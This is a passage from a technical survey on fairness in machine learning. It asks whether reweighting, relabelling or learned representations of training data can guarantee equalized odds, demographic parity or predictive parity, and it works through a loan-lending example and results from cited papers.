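Repairing the training data can satisfy equalized odds in a trivial way. If the agency gave every repayer in the original loan data five times the weight of a defaulter, both lenders would accept everyone, and TPR and FPR would be 1 in both groups. Hardt and colleagues point out that constant decisions like this always satisfy equalized odds. No lender would want this result, which includes 110 loans to defaulters.

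Zeng and colleagues give a more useful counterexample. They prove that resampling the four combinations of group and label in the right proportions changes the Bayes-optimal classifier, meaning the most accurate one possible. The new optimum is the classifier that is most accurate on the original population among those that meet a chosen fairness constraint, such as equal opportunity. A learner that finds this classifier will satisfy the constraint without any fairness term in its training, but one that falls short of it may not, so resampling still doesn't guarantee that the constraint is met.

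### Edited labels and unrepaired features

If a lender tests its classifier on the repaired data before using it, the measured error rates and precision can be misleading, because the repaired labels or features may differ from those of real applicants.

Massaging relabels 15 of B's defaulters as repayers and 15 of A's repayers as defaulters. A group-aware lender that trains on the edited labels ends up with the same rule as after reweighing, which approves applicants with high scores in A and those with high or middle scores in B. How fair that rule looks depends on whether the lender checks it against the original or the edited labels.

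| | Edited labels: A | Edited labels: B | True labels: A | True labels: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPR | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| FPR | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Precision | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.43 |

Equal opportunity holds exactly when measured with the edited labels, but not among the people who would actually repay. The edited labels are even more misleading for the group-blind lender, which again accepts only high scores. Massaging has relabelled all 7 of B's high-scoring defaulters as repayers, so precision in B is 1.00 by the edited labels but 0.56 by actual repayment.

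Demographic parity does not have this problem because it does not use the true label. For criteria that count errors, editing labels changes what counts as an error. Yu and colleagues avoid such repairs because they assume that the recorded data are correct, in which case editing them may mislead the model. Sohn and colleagues allow edited labels but warn that a model trained on them will predict the original labels less accurately.

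If the recorded labels are biased, the edited ones might be closer to the truth, and the right-hand half of the table would then be the misleading one. But confirming this requires knowing which labels were wrong. Kamiran and Calders measured accuracy against the recorded labels even where they suspected bias, because otherwise they would have had to guess who was mislabelled, and the comparison would have favoured whichever method made the same guess.

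If a lender repairs features only in the training data, its decisions on new applicants can be the same as if it had never repaired anything. After the quantile repair of Feldman and colleagues, the credit score runs from 0 to 2 in steps of one half. The most accurate group-blind rule for the repaired score accepts everyone with 1.5 or more, which is 40 people from each group. On average over the random tie-breaks, TPR is 0.60 in A and 0.59 in B, and FPR is 0.10 in A and 0.32 in B. But if new applicants keep their original scores of 2, 1 or 0, only those with a 2 meet the cut-off. The lender then accepts 40% of A and 16% of B, just as a group-blind lender would without any repair, and B's TPR drops to 0.30.

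Researchers disagree about whether to repair the test data as well as the training data. *CausalPre* (2025) repairs only the training data "to reflect real-world deployment", while the original tests of a rival method, OTClean, modified the test data too. Sohn and colleagues assume that new applicants' features go through the same repair as the training data. A repair that looks good under one arrangement may do little under the other, so a published error-rate gap is of little use to a lender who does not know whether the test data was repaired.

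### Demographic parity depends on predictions too

The four-step argument applies equally to acceptance rates, which also depend on predictions. Hardt and colleagues class demographic parity, which compares acceptance rates across groups, as an oblivious criterion like their own. If a repair could not guarantee a criterion simply because the repair comes before the predictions, it could not guarantee demographic parity either.

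Yet the quantile repair does guarantee equal acceptance rates, whichever learner is used, provided that the lender also repairs new applicants' scores and uses nothing else. Different learners still produce different predictions, as described in step 3. One might accept only people with a repaired score of 2, which is 16 people from each group, while another might accept everyone with a score of at least 0.5, which is 70 from each.

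Step 4 therefore does not follow from the first three steps alone. Learners must be able to disagree about whom to accept, and the data must also allow those disagreements to change the criterion, as the reweighed file did for all the criteria considered here. The quantile repair keeps acceptance rates equal across groups whichever learner is used, but error rates can still differ. In the loan example, a cut-off of 1.5 gives an FPR of 0.10 in A and 0.32 in B. Dependence on predictions thus cannot fully explain why equalized odds and predictive parity are harder to secure than demographic parity. It remains open whether training data could have some other property that would keep error rates or precision equal across groups for every learner.

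## Can any property of the data secure a criterion for every classifier trained on it?

A property of the data can secure demographic parity or equalized odds for every classifier trained on it, but can secure predictive parity only if the groups have equal base rates. These results apply when the data is a representation Z of the applicants' features. A lender may train any classifier on Z but sees nothing else about an applicant, not even their group.

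### A condition for each criterion

If Z is independent of the group, both groups have the same mix of inputs, so every classifier on Z satisfies demographic parity. The quantile-repaired credit score is an example of such a Z.

For equalized odds, the same reasoning applies among people who share a true label. Let h(z) be the probability that the classifier accepts someone with the value z, which is 0 or 1 unless the classifier decides partly at random. The acceptance rate among people in group g with true label y is a sum over the values of Z:

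P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = g) = Σ h(z) P(Z = z | Y = y, G = g)

If Z is independent of the group given the true label, the right-hand side is the same for both groups, so every classifier on Z has equal TPR and equal FPR. Zhao, Coston and colleagues state this as a proposition in *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019). Both conditions are also necessary. If some value of Z were more common among A's repayers than among B's, a classifier that accepted only people with that value would have unequal TPRs.

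When base rates differ, no property of the data can secure predictive parity for every classifier trained on it. Every representation allows a classifier that accepts everyone, and that classifier's precision in each group equals the group's base rate, which is 0.60 in A and 0.30 in B. Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021) prove the result this way in *Impossibility results for fair representations*. When base rates are equal, the condition that secures equalized odds also secures predictive parity, because precision depends only on the base rate, TPR and FPR.

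Excluding the accept-everyone classifier used in the proof helps very little, even though no lender needs it. Suppose each value of Z implies the same chance of repayment in both groups. A classifier that accepts a single value satisfies predictive parity. One that accepts two values with different chances has a precision between them that depends on how common each value is in the group. Its precision matches across groups only if the two values occur in the same proportion in A as in B. If Z has three or more values and this holds for every such pair, the whole distribution of Z is the same in both groups, and so are the base rates. So when base rates differ, at least one classifier that rejects some applicants also violates predictive parity. The only exception is a Z with two values, and an agency that released it would in effect be releasing the decisions.

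| Criterion | Condition on Z | What the repairer must know |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Independent of group | Features and groups |
| Equalized odds | Independent of group given the true label | Features, groups and the labels for the task |
| Predictive parity | None, if base rates differ | No knowledge is enough |

Islam and colleagues grouped equalized odds with predictive parity because both depend on predictions that do not exist yet when the data is repaired. They were right that repairing data cannot guarantee predictive parity. A repair can guarantee equalized odds, but only if it uses the labels for the task and also transforms new applicants' data. Reweighing and massaging do not change new data, so they cannot guarantee equalized odds unless the original features already do.

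*The Pokémon Theorem* proves that when base rates differ, a representation Z that satisfies the first two conditions together has no predictive value. Only a classifier that accepts repayers and defaulters equally often can satisfy both criteria. If every classifier on Z is like that, every value of Z is as common among repayers as among defaulters.

### Degrading A's credit scores

The original credit score already meets the condition for equalized odds among defaulters but not among repayers, whose scores are higher in A. An agency can close this gap by leaving B's scores alone and replacing A's at random, with these probabilities:

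| Original score in A | Becomes high | Becomes middle | Becomes low |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Middle | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Low | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

A's repayers started with 60% high, 30% middle and 10% low scores. The share with a high score is now 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.30, the middle share is 0.40 and the low share is 0.30, all as in B. A's defaulters still have 10% high, 30% middle and 60% low scores, because as many of them move into each score as move out of it. The agency needs past applicants' labels to calculate the probabilities, but it doesn't need a new applicant's label, since the same probabilities apply to repayers and defaulters.

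Every classifier that uses only the new score now satisfies equalized odds. Accepting only high scores gives a TPR of 0.30 and an FPR of 0.10 in both groups. Accepting high and middle scores gives 0.70 and 0.40. Even accepting only low scores would give both groups the same rates, 0.30 and 0.60.

The most accurate of these rules accepts high and middle scores, because the middle score now covers 36 repayers and 33 defaulters on average. It makes 71 errors, compared with 56 for the best group-blind rule on the original scores and 50 for the best group-aware one. Its precision is 0.72 in A and 0.43 in B, and its acceptance rates are 0.58 and 0.49, so it still fails the other two criteria.

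The repair destroys information about A. Six in ten of A's high scorers get a lower score, and three in ten get a low score, which the most accurate rule rejects. The largest difference between TPR and FPR at any cut-off falls from 0.50 to 0.30 for A and stays at 0.30 for B. *The Pokémon Theorem* reports the same pattern in ten random splits of each of three real data sets. Requiring exactly equal error rates worsened predictions only for the group that was easier to predict.

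The paper also gives a limit on how much a fair decision can distinguish positive people from negative ones. In each group,

|TPR − FPR| ≤ (gap in acceptance rates + larger of the gaps in TPR and FPR) / gap in base rates

The degraded score reaches this limit exactly, since the left side is 0.30 and the right side is (0.09 + 0) / 0.30 = 0.30. Three methods for learning fair features, including one by Zemel and colleagues, mostly fell well below the limit.

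The agency must know each new applicant's group to choose whose score to degrade, but the lender must not know it. A lender that knew the group would accept high and middle scores in A and only high scores in B, and TPR would be 0.70 in A and 0.30 in B. Any other data that reveals the group or the original score could undo the repair in a similar way.

If the classifier may not use group membership at decision time, the repair must treat each score the same way in A and B, and accuracy falls sharply. Among applicants who repay, high scores are 30 percentage points more common in A than in B, middle scores are 10 points less common, and low scores are 20 points less common. These differences cancel only if the repair treats a third of high scorers like middle scorers and two-thirds like low scorers. The best remaining classifier accepts all middle scorers and a third of high scorers. Its TPR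 is 0.50 and its FPR is 0.33 in both groups, and it makes about 82 errors, compared with 90 for rejecting everyone. It also accepts middle scorers more often than high scorers, which would be hard to explain.

### Malicious, accuracy-driven and fairness-driven users

A guarantee for every classifier protects applicants even from a lender that wants to discriminate. That may be more than a situation calls for. Lechner and colleagues distinguish three kinds of data user and define a fair representation differently for each:

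- A malicious user tries to disadvantage a group, so every classifier on the representation must be fair.
- An accuracy-driven user ignores fairness, so every classifier with the lowest possible error must be fair.
- A fairness-driven user looks for a fair classifier, so at least one must exist that is both fair enough and accurate enough.

With the original credit score and no group column, a malicious lender violates equalized odds most by accepting only applicants with high scores, which gives a TPR gap of 0.30. This is also the most accurate group-blind rule, so a lender that cares only about accuracy produces the same gap. If the data include the group, a malicious lender can raise the gap to 1 by accepting everyone in A and no one in B.

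Adding a feature gives every user more classifiers to choose from. Lechner and colleagues show that it therefore cannot make the worst classifier fairer or take a fair and accurate classifier away from a user who wants one. For the accuracy-driven user, it can increase or reduce fairness. Suppose a lender's only mistakes are loans to some of A's defaulters. A feature that identifies those people removes both the mistakes and the unfairness. But if the lender was making the same share of mistakes in both groups, a feature that identifies only B's defaulters leaves A's mistakes in place and creates a gap. The same feature can have either effect, depending on the other features in the data.

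An agency also cannot protect against malicious users by checking features one at a time. Lechner and colleagues construct an eight-person example with two yes-or-no features, each of which satisfies the condition for equalized odds by itself. The two features agree for everyone in one group and differ for everyone in the other, so a user with both can work out every person's group and be as unfair as possible.

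### New populations and new tasks

Lechner and colleagues call the search for a representation that stays fair across tasks "basically a futile effort". Their results support that claim for quite demanding versions of the goal.

The first results show that a change of population can make any rule that accepts some people and rejects others violate demographic parity as badly as possible. This happens when everyone accepted belongs to one group and everyone rejected belongs to the other. For example, a bank branch might attract high scorers from A and low scorers from B. The agency's quantile-repair tables, built from the original 200 applicants, give those from A a repaired score of 1.5 or 2 and those from B a score of 0.5 or 0. A cut-off of 1.5 then accepts all of the branch's applicants from A and none from B.

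The version for equalized odds keeps each person's true label fixed and covers every classifier except those that are constant, perfect or wrong about everyone. Any other classifier must give different decisions to some people with the same label. In the simplest case, the proof forms one group from the accepted people and the other from the rejected people. It relies on the convention that an error rate counts as zero if a group has nobody with the relevant label.

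Both results let the population change in any way. They do not show that a modest change does much harm, and some changes do none. The degraded score satisfies equalized odds because of how scores are distributed among repayers and among defaulters. If B's base rate rose from 0.30 to 0.50 and those distributions stayed the same, every lender would still have equal error rates. The quantile repair, with its old tables, would no longer equalize acceptance rates, since a cut-off of 1.5 would accept about 45% of B and 40% of A. But its guarantee does not involve labels, so it has the advantage when repayment changes and the applicants' scores do not, as might happen in a recession.

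The main theorem covers two tasks on a fixed population, where at least one task has unequal base rates. No representation can allow perfect prediction on both tasks while ensuring that every classifier satisfies equalized odds on both.

To see why, suppose that Z allows perfect prediction of who repays a loan and of who pays rent on time. The perfect rent classifier is one of the classifiers on Z, so it must satisfy equalized odds when someone uses it to decide on loans. Its TPR for loans is the share of loan repayers who pay their rent, and this must be equal across groups, say 90%. Its FPR is the share of loan defaulters who pay their rent, say 20% in both groups. Now a landlord uses the perfect loan classifier to choose tenants. Its TPR is the share of rent payers who repay loans:

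A: 0.60 × 0.9 / (0.60 × 0.9 + 0.40 × 0.2) = 0.87

B: 0.30 × 0.9 / (0.30 × 0.9 + 0.70 × 0.2) = 0.66

Equalized odds therefore fails for rent. The landlord's TPR equals the rent classifier's precision when it predicts loan repayment, so the theorem restates the conflict between equalized odds and predictive parity. Lechner and colleagues prove it by showing that fairness in both directions fixes the proportions among all four combinations of the two labels, which makes the base rates equal on both tasks. The theorem also needs a condition missing from their statement, that the tasks not be exact opposites (such as predicting repayment and predicting default), because a representation that reveals only who repays is perfect and fair for both.

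Perfect prediction is a strong assumption, and the credit score in the loan example does not allow it. The theorem does not establish how large the gaps must be when predictions are imperfect, which Lechner and colleagues leave to later work. It also does not rule out a repair made for one known task if the repairer has the labels.

### Learning a representation with the labels

With dozens of features, an agency can't write a conversion table like the one for A's scores, so researchers train neural networks to do the conversion. Madras and colleagues train an encoder, the network that produces Z, against an adversary, a second network trained to predict each person's group from Z. For equalized odds, the adversary also gets the true label, and its score gives equal weight to the four combinations of group and label. The encoder is trained to keep useful information in Z while making the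 adversary's predictions as poor as possible.

The guarantee comes from using a classifier's decisions to guess group membership. Suppose a classifier accepts 60% of A's repayers and 30% of B's. Someone who guesses A for accepted repayers and B for rejected ones is right about 60% of A's repayers and 70% of B's. These shares add up to 1.30, when guessing at random would give 1, and the excess of 0.30 is the TPR gap. The same method gives the FPR gap among defaulters. The best possible adversary must therefore score at least the sum of the TPR and FPR gaps of any classifier on Z, and if even that adversary barely beats chance, no lender's classifier can have large gaps. The guarantee depends on having the best possible adversary, though, and a trained one may miss a pattern that a lender's model later finds.

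Madras and colleagues also tested what happens when the task changes. They trained an encoder on health records from more than 60,000 patients, with age (split at 70) as the protected attribute and a label based on an index of the risk of death. They froze the encoder and trained ordinary classifiers on Z to predict ten kinds of insurance claim. On average, the sum of the TPR and FPR gaps was about 20% smaller than for classifiers trained on the raw data. The sum fell from 0.419 to 0.199 for one kind of claim, but only from 0.510 to 0.439 for another. Reusing a representation can evidently help with related tasks, but gaps of this size are still far from equalized odds.

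Zhao and colleagues use two adversaries, one for each true label, and an encoder that does not need a new applicant's group. They also explain why one might prefer this representation to one built for demographic parity. If the representation Z is independent of the group, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least the gap in base rates, however informative the original data are. A representation that is independent of the group only among people with the same true label can still allow perfect prediction, so it has no such minimum. It also cannot produce a gap in acceptance rates larger than the gap in base rates.

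In experiments on census and recidivism data, Zhao and colleagues reduced the equalized-odds gap on both by training against label-aware adversaries. On the census data, they also brought the overall error rates of men and women close together, but lost a good deal of accuracy in doing so. The other methods left a gap of about 12 percentage points between those error rates.

Newer work tries to say more about classifiers that somebody else trains later. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Fair Learning*, replace the adversary with a penalty on distance covariance, a statistic that is zero exactly when two variables are independent. They compute it between Z and the group separately for each true label, and write D for the weighted average. For any later classifier that outputs an acceptance probability and whose complexity is at most M, they prove that

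TPR gap and FPR gap ≤ M / (2c) × √(D / w)

Here w is the smallest weight that the average gives to any label, and c is the smallest product, across labels, of the two groups' shares among people with a given label. The bound is looser when a label is rare or one group is small. Yes-or-no decisions add another term, because a sharp cut-off can magnify a small difference in Z.

To test this, Shi and colleagues froze the representation and trained a new classifier on it with no fairness penalty. For each class, they measured the gap between groups in the rate at which members are correctly recognized, then combined these gaps into one figure. On a data set for predicting the sentiment of texts, with dialect as the protected attribute, the gap was 39.0 percentage points for an ordinary model, 10.5 for the classifier trained together with the representation, and 10.9 for the new classifier. On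 a bank-marketing data set, the corresponding gaps were 2.4, 2.3 and 2.7 points, so the new classifier was slightly worse than the model with no repair. The experiments show that fairness often persists after retraining, but they don't show how tight the guarantee is, because Shi and colleagues did not calculate the bound itself.

A bound estimated from training data can also be too optimistic about new people. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an algorithm that lets the user choose a maximum gap in acceptance rates and an acceptable probability of exceeding it. The algorithm learns a representation on one part of the data and trains an adversary to guess the group. It then uses a held-out part to calculate an upper confidence limit on the gap that the adversary can produce. If the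 limit is too high, the algorithm returns no representation rather than trying another, because repeated attempts would eventually pass the test by luck.

With the acceptable probability set at 10%, the method stayed within the chosen gap in at least 90% of repeated trials on three data sets. Several rival methods, including those of Madras and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues, met the limit on validation data but often exceeded it on test data. The certificate assumes that new people come from the same population, that the held-out sample is large, and that the adversary is the best possible one, which the trained network only approximates.

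These trials certified demographic parity. For equalized odds, Luo and colleagues describe running the test once on people with positive labels and once on people with negative labels, allowing each test half of the acceptable failure probability. The repairer needs a task's labels to do this, so the resulting certificate covers only that task, whereas a certificate for demographic parity covers any task a later user might choose.

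## Can reweighting reach equalized odds when the learner is known?

When the learner is known, reweighting the training data can equalize either TPR or FPR across groups, but it can equalize both only in special cases. Suppose the agency knows that a lender's learner is group-aware and always finds the rule with the smallest weighted error. The agency can then work out the effect of any set of weights before the lender trains a model.

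### From weights to thresholds

Take the applicants in one group who share a credit score, and let η be the share of them who would repay. If every repayer in the group has weight w₁ and every defaulter has weight w₀, accepting these applicants costs (1 − η)w₀ per person in weighted errors, and rejecting them costs ηw₁. The learner accepts them when rejection would cost more, which happens when

η > w₀ / (w₀ + w₁)

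With equal weights, the threshold is 1/2. Reweighing gives A's repayers a weight of 0.75 and its defaulters 1.375, which raises A's threshold to 0.65. Only 60% of A's middle scorers repay, which is why the group-aware lender stopped accepting them. In B, the threshold falls to 0.34 and 36% of middle scorers repay, so the lender started accepting them.

Weights of this kind move the threshold and do nothing else. They change how much repayers and defaulters count, but not how credit scores are spread among the repayers or among the defaulters. The TPR and FPR that go with each cut-off therefore stay the same. These pairs of FPR and TPR make up a group's ROC curve:

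| Scores accepted | A: FPR | A: TPR | B: FPR | B: TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| High | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| High and middle | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| All | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The agency can pick a different row for each group, A and B. Equalized odds requires a point that lies on both groups' curves, and here the only such points are "accept no one" and "accept everyone". Randomized decisions can remove this restriction by putting a group below its own curve, but reweighting cannot make a learner randomize.

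ROC curves can meet elsewhere. If B's score were worse than A's at identifying the safest applicants but better at identifying the riskiest, B's curve would start below A's and end above it. With a finely graded score, the agency could then choose weights that put both groups at the point where the curves cross. But it could not choose where that point lies, and the rule there might accept far too many or far too few applicants for a lender.

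In the loan example, weights bring a useful classifier closest to equalized odds when it accepts high and middle scorers in both groups. Doubling the weight of B's repayers and leaving everyone else at 1 achieves this by lowering B's threshold to 1/3. The only remaining gap is 0.20 in TPR. The lender makes 59 errors, compared with 50 for the most accurate classifier and 71 for the one trained on degraded scores, which satisfied equalized odds. The group-blind lender would learn the same rule from these weights, because middle scorers in the two groups together would count as 42 repayers and 33 defaulters.

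The agreement between the lenders is a coincidence. The threshold formula applies to a group-aware learner flexible enough to treat each group separately. A learner that must use the same coefficients for everyone may respond to new weights by ranking applicants differently, which changes the ROC curves as well as the thresholds.

### Choosing weights for a target

Zeng and colleagues choose weights that produce the thresholds they want. They first derive each group's threshold H in the most accurate classifier that meets a fairness constraint. They then multiply the group's share of positive examples by 1 − H and its share of negative examples by H. By the formula above, a learner that minimizes error on the resulting data will use H as its threshold. They call the method Fair Up- and Down-Sampling because it duplicates or drops rows to reach the required proportions.

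For equal opportunity, a single number t sets both thresholds. Let q be the share of all applicants who are repayers from a given group, which is 0.30 for A and 0.15 for B. The thresholds are

H = q / (2q − t) in A, and H = q / (2q + t) in B

so raising t makes the lender stricter in A and more lenient in B. In the loan example, it has this effect:

| t | Threshold in A | Threshold in B | Accepted in A | Accepted in B | TPR in A minus TPR in B |
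|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | High, middle | High | 0.60 |
| 0.105 | 0.61 | 0.37 | High | High | 0.30 |
| 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.33 | High | High, middle | −0.10 |

The gap jumps from 0.30 to −0.10 without passing through zero, because all of B's middle scorers cross the threshold together. The theorem behind the method rules out such jumps by assuming that the chance of repayment varies continuously, so almost nobody is exactly at the threshold. A three-level credit score violates this assumption. For such data, Zeng and colleagues show that the optimal rule must accept some applicants at random. Here it would accept all high scorers and three-quarters of B's middle scorers, and no choice of weights can specify that fraction.

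Real learners also work from limited data and often miss the best classifier, so the algorithm checks the result and corrects it:

1. Resample the data for the current value of t.
2. Train a classifier on the resampled data by any method.
3. Estimate the gap between the groups from the classifier's predictions on the original data.
4. Adjust t and repeat, halving the range of possible values each time.

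The search works because, in theory, the gap never grows as t rises. Drawing a fresh sample each round would make the classifiers vary too much, so the algorithm keeps the previous sample and only adds or removes rows.

In simulations, the method came very close to the theoretical optimum. Zeng and colleagues generated 10,000 training examples from normal distributions and trained logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability. With a target TPR gap of zero, the average gap on new data was 0.017 and accuracy was 0.730, against a theoretical maximum of 0.731. With a target of 0.10, the gap was 0.101. The test was favourable because the features were continuous and the optimal rules had exactly the form that logistic regression fits. In the version published in 2026, Zeng and colleagues also report that the method can be more accurate than earlier data repairs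 when the permitted gap is small.

The resampling theorem covers a gap in acceptance rates, TPR or FPR, but only one at a time. For equalized odds, Zeng and colleagues give a separate theorem about the most accurate classifier whose TPR and FPR gaps are both at most a positive tolerance δ. This classifier also uses one threshold per group, but two numbers determine the thresholds instead of one. With any threshold rule, each group's TPR and FPR must lie on that group's ROC curve. If the curves stay well apart, the only threshold rules that meet a small δ accept almost no one or almost everyone, and no useful threshold rule achieves exact equality.

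Later work on the same kind of classifier has not provided the missing data repair. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (Yang, Huang and Chang, 2026) extends the theory to several protected attributes at once and includes equalized odds. The two algorithms it proposes work during and after training.

### Reweighting as a correction for biased labels

So far, the weights have been a way to steer a learner. Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, instead justify them as a way to recover true labels from biased ones. They assume that fair labels exist but were never recorded, and that the person or process that produced the recorded labels aimed for accuracy but was biased to some degree. Formally, the recorded labels are as close as possible to the true ones given that amount of bias, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler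 divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.

Under this assumption, a bias that concerns demographic parity multiplies the true odds of a positive label by the same factor for everyone in a group. Suppose a biased record-keeper had halved the odds of a repayment label throughout B. The 12 repayers and 21 defaulters on record at the middle score would then represent true odds of 24 to 21, and doubling the weight of B's recorded repayers would restore those odds. Jiang and Nachum prove that training on suitably weighted data is equivalent to training on the true labels, though for a slightly different mix of applicants. The different mix does not matter if the learner is flexible enough, the weights are right and there is enough data.

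This assumption is strong. For demographic parity, it means that the true base rates are equal and that any difference in the recorded rates comes from bias in the labels. That is false in the loan example, where the labels show who actually repaid. The theory also does not give the size of the bias, so Jiang and Nachum find the weights by trial. They train a classifier, measure how far each group is from the fairness criterion, adjust the weights and train again. They repeated this 100 times in their experiments.

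For equalized odds, the procedure keeps two coefficients per group. It gives a group's positive examples more weight if the group's TPR is below the overall TPR, and its negative examples more weight if its FPR is above the overall FPR. These adjustments make sense for a learner that responds to weights by shifting its thresholds, but they follow the theory only loosely. The exact weights for equalized odds depend on the true labels, which are unknown, so the procedure uses weights that depend only on the group and the recorded label. It also measures TPR and FPR against the recorded labels. If those labels are biased, the procedure equalizes the wrong error rates. If they are correct, there was no label bias to remove, and the method has to be justified by its results.

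It worked quite well on most of the data sets that Jiang and Nachum tried. These are the results for equalized odds on test data, with logistic regression:

| Data set | Violation without weights | Violation with weights | Error without weights | Error with weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 0.145 | 0.038 | 9.4% | 9.5% |
| COMPAS | 0.237 | 0.066 | 31.5% | 35.1% |
| Communities and crime | 0.551 | 0.077 | 11.6% | 26.7% |
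| German credit | 0.112 | 0.110 | 24.9% | 25.5% |
| Census income | 0.120 | 0.022 | 14.2% | 14.6% |

On the bank and census data, the equalized odds violation fell by about three-quarters or more, with almost no increase in the error rate. On the communities data, which covers 1,994 places, the violation fell by even more, but the error rate more than doubled. On the German data, the violation barely changed, though it is hard to conclude much from only 1,000 records.

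Jiang and Nachum tested the label-bias theory more directly with images of handwritten digits. They relabelled a random 20% of the training images as the digit 2, then reweighted the data until the classifier predicted a 2 about 10% of the time, as in the true labels. Accuracy on correctly labelled test images was 96.2%, compared with 88.2% without reweighting and 97.9% with training on the true labels. The correction evidently works when somebody knows the true rate of positives. That rate provides a target for acceptance rates, but knowing it is not enough to check error rates.

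### Balancing labels within each group

FairBalance weights the training data so that positive and negative examples count equally within every group. It sets the weights once, without repeated training. Yu and colleagues derive the weights from the way logistic regression fits data. At the best fit, the model's scores are right on average over the weighted training data, meaning that their total shortfall on positive examples equals their total excess on negative ones. Yu and colleagues assume that the groups' data distributions are independent, which lets them apply this balance within each group. In effect, the model must be able to fit each group's average separately.

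Let a group contain n₁ positive and n₀ negative examples, with average scores s₁ and s₀. The balance is then

w₁n₁(1 − s₁) = w₀n₀s₀

Suppose s₁ and s₀ are each the same in every group, which is equalized odds for average scores instead of decisions. The equation then requires the weighted ratio of positive to negative examples, w₁n₁ to w₀n₀, to be the same in every group. Yu and colleagues call this a necessary condition for equalized odds. Reweighing also meets this condition, since the ratio is 45 to 55 in both groups of the loan example.

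The condition is necessary for scores to satisfy equalized odds, but not for decisions. If every repayer gets five times the weight of a defaulter, the weighted ratios still differ, at 7.5 in A and 2.1 in B, but the lenders accept everyone and so satisfy equalized odds.

FairBalance sets the ratio to exactly 1, which reduces the equation to s₁ + s₀ = 1 in every group. So if positive people in one group score higher on average than those in another, negative people in the first group must score lower on average by the same amount. The average of these two gaps, which Yu and colleagues call the smoothed average odds difference, is therefore zero, but each gap can still be large.

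In the loan example, suppose the model can fit a separate probability of repayment for each score in each group. With FairBalance's weights, repayers average 0.68 in A and 0.55 in B, while defaulters average 0.32 in A and 0.45 in B. The two averages sum to 1 in each group, so the gaps between groups cancel and the smoothed average odds difference is zero, even though B's repayers still look riskier than A's and B's defaulters look safer.

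Giving positives and negatives equal total weight within each group does not guarantee that decisions satisfy equalized odds. With this weighting, w₁ is proportional to 1/p and w₀ to 1/(1 − p), where p is the group's base rate, so the threshold is p. The learner accepts anyone who is more likely to repay than the average member of their group. This threshold maximizes TPR − FPR within each group, but the resulting points on the groups' ROC curves need not coincide. In B, the threshold is 0.30, so the learner accepts high and middle scorers. In A, it is 0.60, which equals the share of middle scorers who repay, so the learner could accept or reject them. If it accepts them, FPR is 0.40 in both groups and TPR differs by 0.20. If it rejects them, FPR differs by 0.30 and TPR by 0.10.

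Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not guarantee equalized odds even on the training data. They trained logistic regression on eight data sets, splitting each at random 30 times, and measured the largest TPR gap between any two groups. In the data set on defaults by 30,000 credit card clients, with groups defined by sex and age, the median gap in the training data was 0.17 after balancing. The corresponding gap in average scores was only 0.01. Most of the remaining inequality therefore arose when the model turned its scores into decisions at a cut-off of 0.5.

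On new data, the method often helps a good deal. With groups defined by both sex and race, the census data gave these median results:

| Census income, test data | Largest TPR gap | Largest average odds difference | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.85 |
| Reweighing | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.84 |
| FairBalance | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.81 |

Balancing clearly beat reweighing here, and it added only a few hundredths of a second to a run of about 1.2 seconds. On the COMPAS data, it reduced the largest TPR gap from 0.23 to 0.07, while accuracy fell from 0.67 to 0.66. But reweighing did better when Yu and colleagues compared gaps in the average scores of people in the positive class. It was in the top rank on six of the eight data sets, and FairBalance on four. This fits the theory, under which balanced weights have an advantage only on the combined measure.

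### Is a repair that uses predictions still a data repair?

The methods that control error rates rely on information about the learner, which they either assume or get by training one. FairBalance assumes how the learner behaves, based on the equations of logistic regression. Fair Up- and Down-Sampling and the method of Jiang and Nachum start from a theory about an ideal learner, but then train a real one and use its predictions to revise the weights. The argument that data repair comes too early to control error rates does not apply to these two methods, because by the second round there are predictions to correct.

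Whether such a method counts as pre-processing is partly a matter of terminology, which researchers use inconsistently. Zeng and colleagues present their resampling as pre-processing. Yu and colleagues classify Li and Liu's method as training-time, although it also only tunes the weights of training examples, to satisfy a criterion such as equal opportunity on validation data.

It is reasonable to call these methods data repair, because they produce the final classifier by ordinary training on weighted or resampled data and can use any learner that accepts such data. They also leave the recorded features and labels unchanged. Jiang and Nachum consider this a legal advantage, since a court might treat training on altered labels as training on falsified data.

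The objection is that the repair no longer comes before learning. To save time, Zeng and colleagues suggest adjusting t while the model trains. In their neural network experiments, they trained for a quarter of the planned time, then updated t 15 times during the rest. Their training-time method multiplies the errors in the learner's objective by the same factors that the resampling applies to the number of rows. If a learner treats two copies of a row like one row with double weight, the two methods differ mainly in where the software stores the factors.

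The agency that releases loan records could publish FairBalance's weights once, but without any guarantee about the lenders' error rates. To adjust the weights using feedback, it would need access to each lender's learner, or at least to the learner's predictions after every round. A lender that trains its own model already has this access. But it could also change the learning objective directly, so it benefits less than the agency from a method that leaves the learner unchanged.

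## How do constraints during training enforce equalized odds?

A lender that trains its own model can measure the model's error rates during training and correct them before training ends, which a single repair made beforehand cannot do. *AdaFair* (Iosifidis and Ntoutsi, 2019) does this with boosting, which combines a sequence of simple classifiers, each trained with more weight on the examples that earlier ones got wrong. After every round, it measures the gaps in FPR and TPR for the combination so far. If B's TPR is 20 percentage points below A's, every repayer from B whom the newest classifier rejected gets 20% more weight in the next round, on top of the usual increase.

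### The reductions approach

Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, turned this kind of feedback into a procedure with a proved guarantee. They reduce fair classification to a series of ordinary training runs in which mistakes on different examples cost different amounts. For equalized odds, the problem is to

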